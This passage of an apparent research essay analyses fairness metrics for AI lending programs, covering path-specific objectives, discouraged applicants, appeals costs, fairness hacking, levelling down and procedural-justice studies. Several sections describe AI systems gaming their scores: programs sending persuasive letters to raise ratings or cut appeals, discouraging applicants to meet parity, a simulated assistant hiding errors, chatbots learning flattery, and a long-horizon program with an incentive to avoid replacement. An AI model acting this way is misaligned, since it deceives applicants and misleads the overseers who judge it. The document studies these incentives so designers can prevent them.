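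They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreement with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common. A bank could penalize persuasive letters in a similar way, but the penalty would have to exceed 0.9. A penalty of 0.6 would cancel the advantage of persuasion under the equal allocation, but the skewed allocation with a persuasive letter would still score 4.9, more than the 4.6 for the equal allocation with a plain letter. The bank would also need a program that could recognize persuasion reliably, and training could exploit that program's mistakes.

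How much people reward agreement depends on who gives the feedback. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, analysed three datasets in which people had chosen between chatbot responses. They measured how much more often the preferred response was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one:

| Dataset | All claims by users | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
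|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers) | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment (people in five countries) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. Many of the positive gaps came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. This weakens the claim that people generally reward flattery, though the Chatbot Arena result shows that some groups do in some situations.

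Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model using an automated judge. The model's inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the judge's instructions emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony than when they suppressed them. The researchers had chosen the values most likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it. Putting a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models, with no further training. Therefore, not all of a deployed chatbot's flattery comes from its training on approval.

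None of these systems allocated loans or other goods, so they provide indirect evidence about a program that both makes a decision and explains it.

### Predicting the rating of an uninfluenced person

A designer may want applicants' views to count without giving the program a reason to manipulate them. Everitt and colleagues suggest a solution to a similar problem in content recommendation. A program that earns a point for each click has an incentive to change users' opinions, for example by stirring up strong emotions that make their clicks easier to predict. The designer could instead reward the program for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from users' original opinions, so that changing those opinions would no longer raise the score.

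The bank could do the same by predicting how applicants would rate each allocation after receiving a plain letter. With earnings included, the equal allocation would score 4.6 and the skewed one 4.1, whichever letter the program actually sent. The program would choose the equal allocation because people who had not been manipulated would consider it fairer.

The prediction has to leave out the effects of manipulation. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the click model to predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw it alone. If the bank trains its model on past ratings, some may come from applicants who received persuasive letters. Let p be the share who did, assumed to be the same for both allocations. The predicted scores are then:

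- equal allocation: 4.6 + 0.6p;
- skewed allocation: 3.6 + 1.4p + 0.5 = 4.1 + 1.4p.

The skewed allocation wins if p exceeds 0.625. A bank that regularly retrained its model on recent ratings could cross this threshold without noticing, and the program's letters would again affect its future scores.

Applicants whom the bank has not influenced may also be badly informed. The example assumes that people who receive a plain letter can tell an equal allocation from a skewed one. If their ratings depended only on their own results and the letter, both allocations could get nearly the same predicted rating, and the bank would choose the skewed one because it earns more. The bank could instead predict the ratings of people who knew the approval rates for both groups, but to collect such ratings it would have to tell some people about any skew, which it may not want to do.

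The program would still have no reason to explain its decisions, because its score would depend on the predicted response to a plain letter, not on what the program actually wrote.

### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalizes this approach. It focuses on "delicate states", which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs are one example, and perceived fairness is plausibly another. A path-specific objective rewards an agent only for effects that occur through causal paths the designer has approved. The designer chooses a default action and scores each decision as if the delicate state had developed as it would have under that default.

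Their simplest example is an agent hurrying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person standing beside a river is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. A path-specific objective scores the agent as if the person were still in the way, so the agent takes the long route. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short route. Similarly, a bank's program might avoid misleading applicants but still take advantage of those someone else had misled.

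In the loan example, the result depends on which paths the designer cuts and which default they choose. The scores below are ratings plus earnings.

| What the designer fixes | Equal allocation | Skewed allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness, at its value for an equal allocation and a plain letter | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Only the letter's effect, with a plain letter as the default | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Only the letter's effect, with a persuasive letter as the default | 5.2 | 5.5 |

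Holding perceived fairness fixed removes any incentive to manipulate it, but ratings then no longer discourage the skewed allocation. Removing only the letter's effect on ratings lets them still discourage it. With a plain letter as the default, this approach gives the same scores as correctly predicting uninfluenced applicants' ratings. But if the designer makes the persuasive letter the default, perhaps because the bank has always sent one, the program chooses the skewed allocation again.

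No default is neutral, since even silence can affect how fair a decision seems. The bank could choose a letter with honest reasons as the default, but the program would then be rewarded for the effect of those reasons even if it left them out. To reward honest explanation but not manipulation, the bank would have to split the letter's effect into two paths, even though both work through the same words. It would then need a way to measure honesty that didn't depend on ratings.

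The method also requires estimates of what would have happened under the default. For a single decision, the bank could send plain letters to a random sample of applicants and ask for their ratings. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone can't identify these effects over several steps. To account for how one refusal affects an applicant's view of the next, a designer would need further assumptions or a realistic simulation of how people form such views. The researchers add that mental states are hard to observe, that the causal diagram may be hard to draw, and that deciding which states are delicate is an ethical choice.

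### Effects without an incentive

A program can influence people without any incentive to do so. Persuasive and plain letters earn the same reward under the parity score, so by the formula from Shapira and colleagues, training doesn't change their relative probabilities. If the original program wrote persuasive letters half the time, it would still do so after training, however strong the training was. So if the bank uses a language model that has already learned to flatter from users' approval, training on the parity score would neither worsen nor correct the habit.

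Penalties for the resources used to produce letters can shift the balance further. If half of the original letters contained honest reasons, a penalty of 0.1 on those letters would reduce their share to about 38% with β = 5, and stronger training would reduce it towards zero. Persuasive letters would likewise become more common if they took slightly fewer resources to produce than plain ones, even though the program would gain nothing from their effect on applicants.

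Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated unintended influence in a simulation of content recommendation with ten types of users and ten types of articles. The recommender earned a point for each click, and users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. A path-specific objective slowed this change without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations had some effect on users' interests.

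Removing an incentive is therefore safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because many influences push people in different directions. Perceived fairness may be less stable in lending because applicants depend heavily on one letter.

Everitt and colleagues proved the path criterion for diagrams with a single decision. That decision can be the choice of a policy, a rule for acting in every situation, but a designer whose diagram covers only one round of lending can miss effects on later rounds. The criterion also can't compare the strength of incentives, and causal diagrams don't easily represent relationships that change over time.

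The designer must also know which arrows belong in the diagram. A bank can confirm that its scoring formula doesn't include ratings, but applicants' perceptions could still affect the score through appeals, who applies next time, or the goals of the staff who adjust the program.

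## How the incentive can return under a metric target

Scoring a lending program on demographic parity instead of applicants' ratings removes the direct reward for changing how people feel. But someone who expects unfair treatment may never apply for a loan, and someone who feels cheated may repay less reliably, appeal or complain. If any of these reactions affects the program's score, or the bank's decision to keep the program, the program can again be rewarded for persuading people that it is fair.

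Evidence from deployed systems is limited. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta could meet a fairness target for housing adverts while fewer people saw them, but this did not involve perceptions of fairness. The argument that the incentive can return through perceptions is based mainly on theory, simulations and invented examples.

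### Who applies

Suppose that 100 people apply from each of two groups, and the bank accepts 50 from group A and 30 from group B. The gap in acceptance rates is 20 percentage points. The bank could close it by discouraging 40 of the 70 people in B whom it would have refused from applying. It would then accept 30 of the remaining 60, or 50%, and satisfy parity. The same 80 people would get loans as before.

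| | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone applies | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 20 points |
| 40 people in B who would be refused stay away | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 60 (50%) | 0 |
| 40 people in B stay away at random | 50 of 100 (50%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 20 points |
| 67 extra people in A apply and are refused | 50 of 167 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0 |

The program has to influence people it would refuse, mainly in one group, because discouraging people at random wouldn't help it. Refusal letters make this easier because they go to people the program has already refused, who might apply again. The program has this incentive only if its score also covers those later applications. Flattering people in A who have no real chance of a loan into applying would also work.

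Equalized odds has the same weakness. If the bank approves 24 of B's 40 qualified applicants, the true positive rate is 60%. The rate rises to 80% if 10 of the 16 it would have refused do not apply.

Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection*, modelled a firm that screens job applicants and then requires those who pass to take a costly test. For each group, the firm publishes what share of the people who pass the screening turn out to be qualified. Members of a group apply if that share is at least as high as the cost of the test, measured as a fraction of the job's value. The firm wants its screening to be accurate among the people who apply, so it can benefit from discouraging some groups from applying. Horowitz and colleagues proved that if every group's base rate is below the cost and the firm can adjust its screening separately for each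 group, the most accurate screening attracts only one group.

They also simulated applications using real data on people from four racial groups. With a cost of 0.7, a conventionally trained program attracted an average of 3.0 groups and judged 85.2% of applicants correctly. A program trained to anticipate who would apply attracted 1.1 groups and judged 91.1% correctly. This supports the claim that a program can gain by shaping its applicant pool, but not that perceived fairness is an effective way to do it, because the simulated applicants responded to statistics about their chances rather than to a sense of injustice.

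An obvious remedy is to measure parity over the original population, as it was before anyone decided whether to apply. In the loan example, 30 of the original 100 people in B get loans no matter who stays away, so the gap remains 20 points. Horowitz and colleagues also recommend this, because a firm that had to satisfy parity only among applicants could drop any group that made parity difficult. But parity doesn't make applying worthwhile. When they added this requirement to the simulation, the average number of groups that applied was only 0.6 out of four, so in some runs nobody applied.

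They argue that parity at least limits the firm's power by making groups apply in order of their base rates. Their derivation uses the formula:

qualified share of those accepted in a group = overall qualified share × group's base rate / overall base rate

This also requires the program to find the same proportion of qualified people in every group, which parity does not guarantee. With base rates of 60% in A and 40% in B, a program could accept 50 out of 100 people from each group, choosing at random in A and accurately in B. It would then accept about 30 of the 60 qualified people in A and all 40 in B. At a cost of 0.7, only people in B would apply, although their base rate is lower.

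A bank may also struggle to define the population. It can count people who start an application and give up, but not people who never contact it, and some people don't want a loan. Meta's system, by contrast, uses a population defined in advance. To settle allegations of discriminatory housing adverts, the company agreed with the US Department of Justice in 2022 to bring the audience that sees each advert closer to its "eligible audience", the recently active users who match the advertiser's criteria. However, compliance is measured in impressions, the number of times an advert appears, rather than in people. Imana and colleagues point out that showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced.

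US regulators anticipated the problem of discouraged applicants. The 80% warning level comes from hiring guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024). In the loan example, discouragement raises the ratio of B's acceptance rate to A's from 60% to 100%, above the warning level. Under the guidelines, differences too small to trigger the warning can still count against an employer whose actions have discouraged applicants disproportionately by race, sex or ethnic group. The guidelines also allow for special recruiting that makes a group's applicants atypical.

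These safeguards are weakening. According to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026), on October 16, 2026, the EEOC sent for review a rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of the guidelines. Employers would still be liable under the Civil Rights Act for practices with unjustified unequal effects.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used to prohibit lenders from making any statement that would discourage a reasonable person, on the basis of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, from applying. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) narrows this to statements that the lender knows, or should know, would make a reasonable person expect refusal or worse terms because of such a characteristic. It adds that encouraging one group can't count as discouraging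 another. A lender might therefore be allowed to send a letter saying that people with the applicant's income rarely succeed, even if such letters mostly discouraged people in B.

### How feelings can change the outcome data

Equalized odds depends on whether people repay, which their feelings about the bank might influence. Researchers call a prediction performative when decisions based on it change the outcome it was meant to predict. For example, a bank that charges some borrowers more because it expects them to default may make them more likely to do so. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) argues that a performative system can satisfy a fairness condition in its training data and violate it in use, even if the population stays the same.

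To extend this argument to perceived fairness, we must also assume that people who feel unfairly treated repay less often. The bank satisfied equalized odds by accepting 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both groups. The table shows what its records would look like if a quarter of the qualified borrowers felt cheated and defaulted.

| | True positive rate | False positive rate |
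|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes their behaviour | A 80%, B 80% | A 20%, B 20% |
| A quarter of B's qualified borrowers default | A 80%, B 75% | A 20%, B 29.4% |
| A quarter of both groups' qualified borrowers default | A 75%, B 75% | A 38.5%, B 29.4% |

The bank makes the same decisions in all three cases, but it satisfies equalized odds only in the first. Even when the same fraction of qualified borrowers defaults in each group, the false positive rates differ because the groups started with different base rates. A program could improve its score by sending borrowers a letter, honest or misleading, that made them feel better treated.

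People who leave the bank can distort the data too. A bank already lacks repayment data on the applicants it refused, which researchers call the selective labels problem, and it may also lose track of borrowers who move their loans elsewhere. Suppose 8 of B's 12 unqualified borrowers moved their loans before missing a payment. With the refused applicants still counted, B's false positive rate would appear to be 7.7% instead of 20%. A program whose false positive rate in B was too high could then benefit from annoying its riskiest borrowers until they left.

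Demographic parity avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on outcomes. For equalized odds, the evidence that perceived fairness affects outcomes is indirect, because the workplace studies linked it to trust and commitment, which are different from repaying a loan.

*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* recommends conditions based on counterfactual outcomes, meaning what would have happened to people under a given decision. A bank could adapt this by asking who would repay after getting a loan and a plain letter. As with ratings, it could send plain letters to a random sample, then calculate the metric from those borrowers' repayments. The bank would have to wait for the loans to mature, and estimates for small groups would be unreliable. It would also still need causal assumptions about the people it refused.

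### The cost of appeals

A program can have an incentive to influence feelings even if it uses no ratings or repayment data. In the four-option example, the bank scored its program on earnings minus ten times the parity gap, and the plain and persuasive letters tied. Now suppose the bank also deducts the cost of handling appeals, which is 0.3 after a plain refusal and 0.1 after a persuasive one.

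| Allocation and letter | Score before appeals | Cost of appeals | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, plain | 0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Equal, persuasive | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Skewed, plain | −1.5 | 0.3 | −1.8 |
| Skewed, persuasive | −1.5 | 0.1 | −1.6 |

The program still chooses the equal allocation, but it now sends the persuasive letter. That letter makes the decision seem fairer, so fewer people appeal, and the lower cost of appeals improves the score. Because the letters were otherwise tied, even a tiny saving would have been enough to decide between them.

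Fewer appeals can help if the letter clears up a misunderstanding, but they can also leave mistakes uncorrected. In an earlier example, hearings reversed 5 of a bank's 20 mistaken refusals. If a persuasive letter prevented two thirds of all appeals, including two thirds of those that would have succeeded, about three of those five people would go without a loan. A metric that compares the groups would barely change, because their true positive rates would remain close.

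The bank could instead charge the program a fixed 0.3 whichever letter it sends. The letters would again score the same, but the program would gain nothing by writing a clearer one. Alternatively, the bank could take letter-writing away from the program, for example by giving it to a different team. This works only if the bank doesn't judge that team by how few people appeal. Even then, the program could save money by refusing people who seem unlikely to appeal. If it chose them from within each group, the parity gap wouldn't change.

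No study of a deployed lending system supports these figures. The closest experiment is the simulation by Williams and colleagues, in which a booking assistant learned to hide errors because users gave bad ratings when told about them. An appeal creates a similar incentive for a lending program to hide a weakness in its decision, but real applicants may behave differently from simulated users.

### Which systems the bank keeps

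Even if the training score ignores appeals, complaints and lost customers, the people who run the bank probably don't. They decide which programs to renew, replace or copy. If persuasive programs attract fewer complaints, they may become more common even if none were trained to persuade.

Suppose half the lending programs on the market write persuasive letters, and each year banks keep 90% of the persuasive programs and 70% of the plain ones. The odds that a surviving program is persuasive then grow by a factor of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, each year. Persuasive programs make up about 78% of the survivors after five years and about 93% after ten.

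This effect occurs only if programs differ in how persuasive they are and banks choose partly on the reactions that persuasion influences. If banks replace discarded programs, the effect will weaken unless the new programs resemble the survivors. Individual programs still have no incentive to persuade, because their scores don't depend on being kept. A program trained to maximize its score over many years could have one if being replaced would end its rewards.

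A bank could set its renewal criteria in advance and exclude satisfaction and the number of complaints. But complaints also reveal genuine mistreatment, and applicants have few other ways to draw attention to it. Counting only complaints that an investigator upholds would exclude some groundless ones. It would still favour persuasive programs, because an applicant may never complain if a letter has misled her about her treatment. Managers also have to care about customers who leave, whatever the official criteria are.

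Companies compare versions of a system by users' approval, as Han and colleagues did with Meta's chatbot. Their experiment doesn't show how banks choose lending programs, so it is uncertain whether this effect occurs in lending and, if it does, how quickly.

### Choosing which results to publish

Publishing a metric can also influence how fair people think a system is. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a table of unequal error rates lowered people's ratings of an algorithm. A bank that wants to look fair therefore has a reason to be selective about which figures it publishes.

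The bank that satisfies equalized odds could truthfully report either that its error rates are the same in both groups or that it approves 56% of group A and 44% of group B. It could also choose a period that makes its approval rates look equal. Suppose it approved 60% of A and 40% of B between January and June, then the reverse between July and December. If each group had the same number of applicants in both halves of the year, the yearly rate would be 50% for both groups. A longer period is sometimes justified. The EEOC guidelines allow evidence from a longer period when the numbers are too small to be reliable.

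*Fairness Hacking* (2023) distinguishes selecting groups within one metric from selecting among metrics, and shows that both are possible with real datasets. It compares selecting groups to p-hacking, in which researchers run many analyses and report the ones that give the result they want. Critics can be selective too, since two people could each choose a grouping that suits them and claim that the same algorithm is biased against their own group.

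Meta's settlement requires the racial mix of impressions to be within 10 percentage points of the target for 81% of housing adverts with at least 1,000 impressions. The 81% figure could give a misleading idea of how many people benefit, because the exempt 19% could be the largest adverts. Imana and colleagues used data on about 33,000 political adverts to estimate that, in that case, the exempt adverts would account for 78.9% of all impressions. They present this as something the settlement allows, and give no evidence that Meta does it.

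The researchers did find a difference between Meta's public commitment and its system's performance. Meta has voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit adverts. The researchers repeatedly ran an advert for a hair product that they expected Meta to show disproportionately to Black women. Black users received 60% to 65% of the impressions when the system was off, and 43% to 44% when the researchers labelled the advert as housing. With an employment or credit label, the share was 55% to 60%, not much lower than when the system was off. Someone who knew only that Meta had extended the system might expect a larger reduction. The test used one advert and three audiences, so the difference may vary for other adverts.

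Choosing the metric, groups and period before seeing the results would prevent much of this selection, but a bank can still choose a metric because it expects to do well on it. Publishing the underlying counts would let others calculate the metrics that the bank left out, but those counts can compromise people's privacy when groups are small. An outside reviewer helps only if the data are reliable. Meta's reviewer works from figures that Meta supplies every four months and has limited means of checking them.

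Publication also depends on someone collecting the data. The National Law Review reports that a separate EEOC proposal would end the requirement to keep records for analysing selection by race, sex and ethnicity. Full and honest publication can also change who applies, since applicants in Horowitz and colleagues' model used published statistics to decide whether to apply.

### Levelling down

A bank can also close a gap by treating the better-off group worse, which is called levelling down. Starting again from 50 loans in A and 30 in B, with 100 applicants in each group, the bank could satisfy demographic parity in several ways:

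| | Loans in A | Loans in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original allocation | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Raise B to A's level | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Move ten loans from A to B | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Cut A to B's level | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The parity gap is zero in the last three rows, but the final option takes loans away from 20 people without giving anyone else a loan. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) attributes such results to strict egalitarianism, which measures justice only by equality. The paper argues that researchers have adopted this view by default and that it leads to avoidable harm.

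Philosophers have long used levelling down as an objection to strict egalitarianism, since the view can favour making everybody equally badly off over letting some people do better than others. Campbell Brown has replied that critics need to explain what they mean by saying that one situation is better than another "in a respect". An egalitarian could hold that cutting A's loans improves equality but makes things worse overall. Brown's reply may defend egalitarianism, but it doesn't defend scoring a program only on the size of the gap, because that score leaves out whether things are worse overall.

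The audit of Meta found levelling down in practice. Meta's system adjusts the bids that determine who sees an advert. Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical adverts, each with a budget of $20 for 24 hours. They turned the system on for one advert in each pair by labelling it as housing. On average, the system reduced the number of people who saw an advert by 9.82% and increased the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12.02%. In four of the six pairs using the hair product advert, both groups being compared saw it less with the system on.

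The researchers gave the two adverts in each pair different audiences to stop the adverts from competing with each other, so differences in outside competition could explain part of the result. They also used small budgets and adverts that weren't really for housing. But they repeated each comparison on three audiences, which makes the overall fall in reach harder to attribute to a single unusual audience.

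Constraints on harm can prevent levelling down. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that the number of impressions not fall. In the loan example, a similar rule against reducing the total number of loans would exclude the final option but still let the bank move ten loans from A to B. A stricter rule that neither group may lose loans would exclude that move too. If the bank could afford only 80 loans, it could not satisfy both the stricter rule and parity.

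Neither rule would stop the bank from discouraging applicants in B, because A would still get 50 loans and B 30. The bank would also have to fix the population in advance.

Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler approach that splits an advertiser's budget. They found that it reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost, so the losses in Meta's system were not necessary to balance its audiences.

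## What voice, respect and reasons add

A bank can equalize approval rates across a fixed population, avoid levelling down, and still refuse an applicant without hearing her side or telling her why. How much she loses by not being heard depends on what a hearing is for. Psychologists have two main accounts, that a hearing helps people get the outcomes they want and that it shows them whether the people in charge respect them.

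### Control and standing

Thibaut and Walker favoured the first account. They distinguished two kinds of control over a dispute, as MacCoun (2005) explains in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*. Decision control is the power to shape the outcome directly, and process control is the power to influence which evidence and arguments the decision maker hears.

| Procedure | Process control | Decision control |
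|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | The parties | The parties |
| Mediation | Shared with the mediator | The parties |
| Adversarial trial | The parties | Judge or jury |
| Investigation by an official | The official | The official |

Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine disputes and ways of resolving them. A strong majority considered the adversarial procedure the fairest. The descriptions left out words such as "judge" and "lawyer", so the students weren't simply choosing the courts they knew. Later researchers found the same preference in European countries where judges lead the investigation, although people in Asian countries were split between the adversarial procedure and mediation. Thibaut and Walker thought people valued process control because it gave them a better chance of winning.

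Allan Lind and Tom Tyler developed the second account in the 1980s. They argued that authorities who listen to someone show that they value her opinions and regard her as a full member of the group. So a hearing could matter to her even if it could not change the decision.

Leventhal's rules for fair procedures, such as accuracy and the chance to correct mistakes, fit both accounts. Correcting an outdated address could get an applicant her loan, and it could also show her that the bank takes her seriously. A list of what people find fair therefore doesn't show which account is right.

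Evidence from New Jersey favours the second account, though not decisively. In the 1980s, the state's courts began sending smaller car accident claims to arbitration, a simple, informal hearing with a non-binding result. Officials expected fewer trials, but the number hardly changed. Private settlements fell from 92% to 45% of cases, and cases took longer to finish. In surveys, litigants rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or saving money. However, people may be reluctant to tell a researcher that they mainly want money, and arbitration also gave them a chance of a better result than a settlement.

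### Voice that comes too late

Researchers can separate the accounts more clearly by letting people speak after the decision, when speaking should no longer help them. Lind, Kanfer and Earley did this in a 1990 experiment with 179 students, who received a goal for a work task. Some gave their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some gave it afterwards, and the rest had no chance to give it.

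The students who spoke first rated the procedure as fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who never spoke. The benefit of speaking too late supports Lind and Tyler's account. The extra benefit of speaking in time fits Thibaut and Walker's, although asking for someone's opinion too late to use it may also seem less respectful. The students' sense of control explained only part of the effect of voice.

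This interpretation assumes that the students knew it was too late to change their goal. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) cites research by Shapiro and Brett in which people who spoke after a decision often thought they might still affect the outcome. If the students in the 1990 experiment had some hope of changing their goal, their ratings are weaker evidence that people value voice for its own sake.

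Hildreth and colleagues took a more direct approach by asking people how likely they thought they were to win. In their first experiment, 129 students had five minutes to list uses for a cardboard box. The researchers said that the more creative half would win $5. Some students then explained in writing why their ideas were creative. Others were told that the researchers usually asked for an explanation but would skip it this time, and wrote about their hometown instead.

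The students who explained their ideas were more confident of winning, but explaining them didn't raise their average chances, because half of the group would win whatever anyone wrote. Voice also raised the fairness rating from 6.48 to 6.88 on a scale from 1 to 8. Higher hopes didn't explain this increase, because students who expected to win were hardly more likely than the rest to consider the procedure fair (the correlation was 0.035).

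The second experiment had 355 participants and added a group who wrote about their hometown and were not told that anyone could explain their ideas. Participants also rated how respected they felt.

| | Had a voice | No voice, never mentioned | No voice, openly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation of winning (average of all participants = 0) | 0.26 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Feeling respected (1 to 8) | 5.63 | 5.49 | 5.23 |
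| Fairness of the procedure (1 to 8) | 6.58 | 6.28 | 6.09 |

Feeling respected explained much of the difference in fairness ratings between people who had a voice and people whom the researchers openly denied one, but expectations of winning did not. Neither explained a significant part of the smaller difference between people who had a voice and people who never heard about it.

The result is therefore stronger evidence that refusing a hearing does harm than that granting one helps. Participants who heard that the researchers were skipping the usual step may have felt slighted. Hildreth and colleagues suggest that the other group had no reason to expect a voice and so didn't miss it. Bank applicants could be in either position, depending on whether they know that other people get to appeal.

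Two features of these experiments limit their support for the second account. Participants rated respect and fairness in the same questionnaire, and the ratings correlated at 0.67, so people who enjoyed the session may have rated both highly. The prizes were also small, and someone who needs a loan to buy a home may care more about whether a hearing helps her get it.

Having a voice may affect people even if they don't use it. In a laboratory experiment with 100 students, *Action or opportunity* (Avery, 2000) found that the opportunity to speak predicted fairness ratings, but actually speaking did not. This suggests that a bank could improve its fairness ratings by advertising an appeal process that few people use. The result also fits a more favourable interpretation, that people are glad to have a safeguard even when they don't need it.

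### Trust compared with satisfaction

Experiments like these measure reactions to a brief encounter with a stranger. By contrast, the survey of pay raises mentioned earlier (Folger and Konovsky, 1989, *Effects of Procedural and Distributive Justice on Reactions to Pay Raise Decisions*) covered 217 plant employees who had worked for their company for five years on average. The table shows how much of the variation in three attitudes each kind of fairness explained beyond what the other explained.

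| | Trust in supervisor | Commitment to the company | Satisfaction with the raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural fairness, beyond distributive | 25.0% | 10.9% | 8.6% |
| Distributive fairness, beyond procedural | 0.5% (not significant) | 2.2% (not significant) | 18.7% |

If the same pattern held in lending, a bank that improved only how it allocates loans could make applicants happier with their results without making them trust it more. But the survey took place at a single time, so employees who already trusted a supervisor may have judged how the supervisor set their pay more generously. Some employees may also give favourable answers to everything, but that wouldn't easily explain why distributive fairness predicted satisfaction and not trust.

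The survey can't isolate the effect of voice either. A scale called "feedback" predicted all three attitudes better than any other part of procedural fairness, but it combined employees' chance to give their side with the supervisor's honesty, consistent standards and familiarity with their work. A supervisor could do well on most of these without asking for anyone's opinion.

Folger and Konovsky suggest why fair pay might do little for trust. Employees have already earned their pay by working, so receiving it shows them no additional respect. If a strict formula sets the amount, any supervisor would arrive at the same figure, so employees have no reason to credit their own. They warn that companies that replace judgment with formulas to make outcomes fair may weaken employees' sense that the procedure is fair, on which trust depends. They didn't test this, but it directly challenges a lending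 program whose only target is a formula.

### Appeals, explanations and human oversight

Whether these findings extend to AI depends partly on which features of a procedure people notice. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, varied several features at once. They asked 267 people to read about Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application a bank's algorithm had rejected. Different participants read different versions:

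- Kim either received no explanation or learned how much each piece of information had counted and what would have led to approval.
- The algorithm either worked alone or passed cases to an employee when its confidence was low.
- Kim either had no appeal, could object and send new information, or could ask a different human to decide again using the original information.
- The loan was for either a house or a holiday.

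Explanations raised ratings of informational fairness, and the chance to appeal raised ratings of procedural fairness. Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness ratings. The data were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one, which is moderate evidence for no effect. The effect of being able to appeal didn't depend on whether Kim wanted a house or a holiday.

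The benefit of an appeal was narrower than it sounds. Most of it came from a question about whether Kim could have the decision corrected, and participants who had just read about an appeal process would naturally say yes. The answers about voice and influence were less favourable. On a scale from −3 to 3, they averaged:

| | No appeal | Appeal with new information | Appeal to a different human |
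|---|---|---|---|
| Kim had a voice | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim could influence the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

Participants on average disagreed that Kim had a voice, even with an appeal. They gave the two kinds of appeal similar scores for voice, although only one let Kim say anything new. Their ratings evidently reflected something other than the chance to state one's case, perhaps the reassurance of having a human look at it.

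Participants judged a stranger's rejection, and none of them went through an appeal. Yurrita and colleagues chose this design because people's own results strongly affect their ratings, but it means the experiment measured how an appeal process looks to an outsider. They also cite an experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues that tested several appeal designs, none of which made a decision seem fairer to the people it affected.

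Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, found that human involvement did affect how fair people thought decisions were. Participants read about predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement. They rated decisions fairest when an official used an algorithm's prediction but always analysed the case as well, and least fair when the algorithm decided alone. Part of the difference came from how accurate people thought each procedure was.

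These studies may disagree because they involved humans in different ways. An official who analyses every case has considered each person affected, while an employee who sees only the algorithm's least confident decisions may never have looked at Kim's application. In their comments, some of Yurrita and colleagues' participants asked for a human to make every final decision, and others wanted Kim to be able to talk to somebody. Oversight that mainly catches errors doesn't provide either. The studies also differ in setting, and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants didn't know the result of any individual case.

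*A Meta-Analysis and Review About the (Un)Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, 2023) combined 21 business and management studies with 7,818 participants. Participants considered algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones, and organizations that used them less attractive. This was a conference paper without peer review.

An average of this kind can obscure large differences between situations. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe a survey by Marcinkowski and colleagues in which students considered an algorithm fairer and less biased than a human admissions committee. They also describe a study by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred traffic cameras to police officers after seeing a picture that suggested the local force employed few Black officers. People who expect disrespect from a human decision maker may welcome a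 procedure with less human contact.

Learning about a procedure can also make it seem fairer when it shouldn't. Juijn, Stoimenova and colleagues (2023), in *Perceived Algorithmic Fairness using Organizational Justice Theory*, showed crowdworkers the results of a hiring algorithm. Those who also learned how it reached its decisions considered it fairer, even when gender was one of the main features. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, in which a chart revealing the influence of gender lowered fairness ratings. Those participants specifically rated fairness between men and women, so their attention was already on gender. Information about a procedure may make it seem more open while exposing a particular fault, so the rating could depend on which question researchers ask.

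The participants in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) cared about control in a different sense. They used Kiva, a website where people lend small sums to borrowers, and discussed how it should recommend loans. One worried that recommendations based on a lender's earlier choices would create an echo chamber, showing only loans from certain countries or sectors. Here voice in a decision meant being able to choose for oneself, and an appeal afterwards wouldn't restore that. The participants were lenders, and the borrowers who depend on their choices might have different concerns.

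### AI systems that hear people's cases

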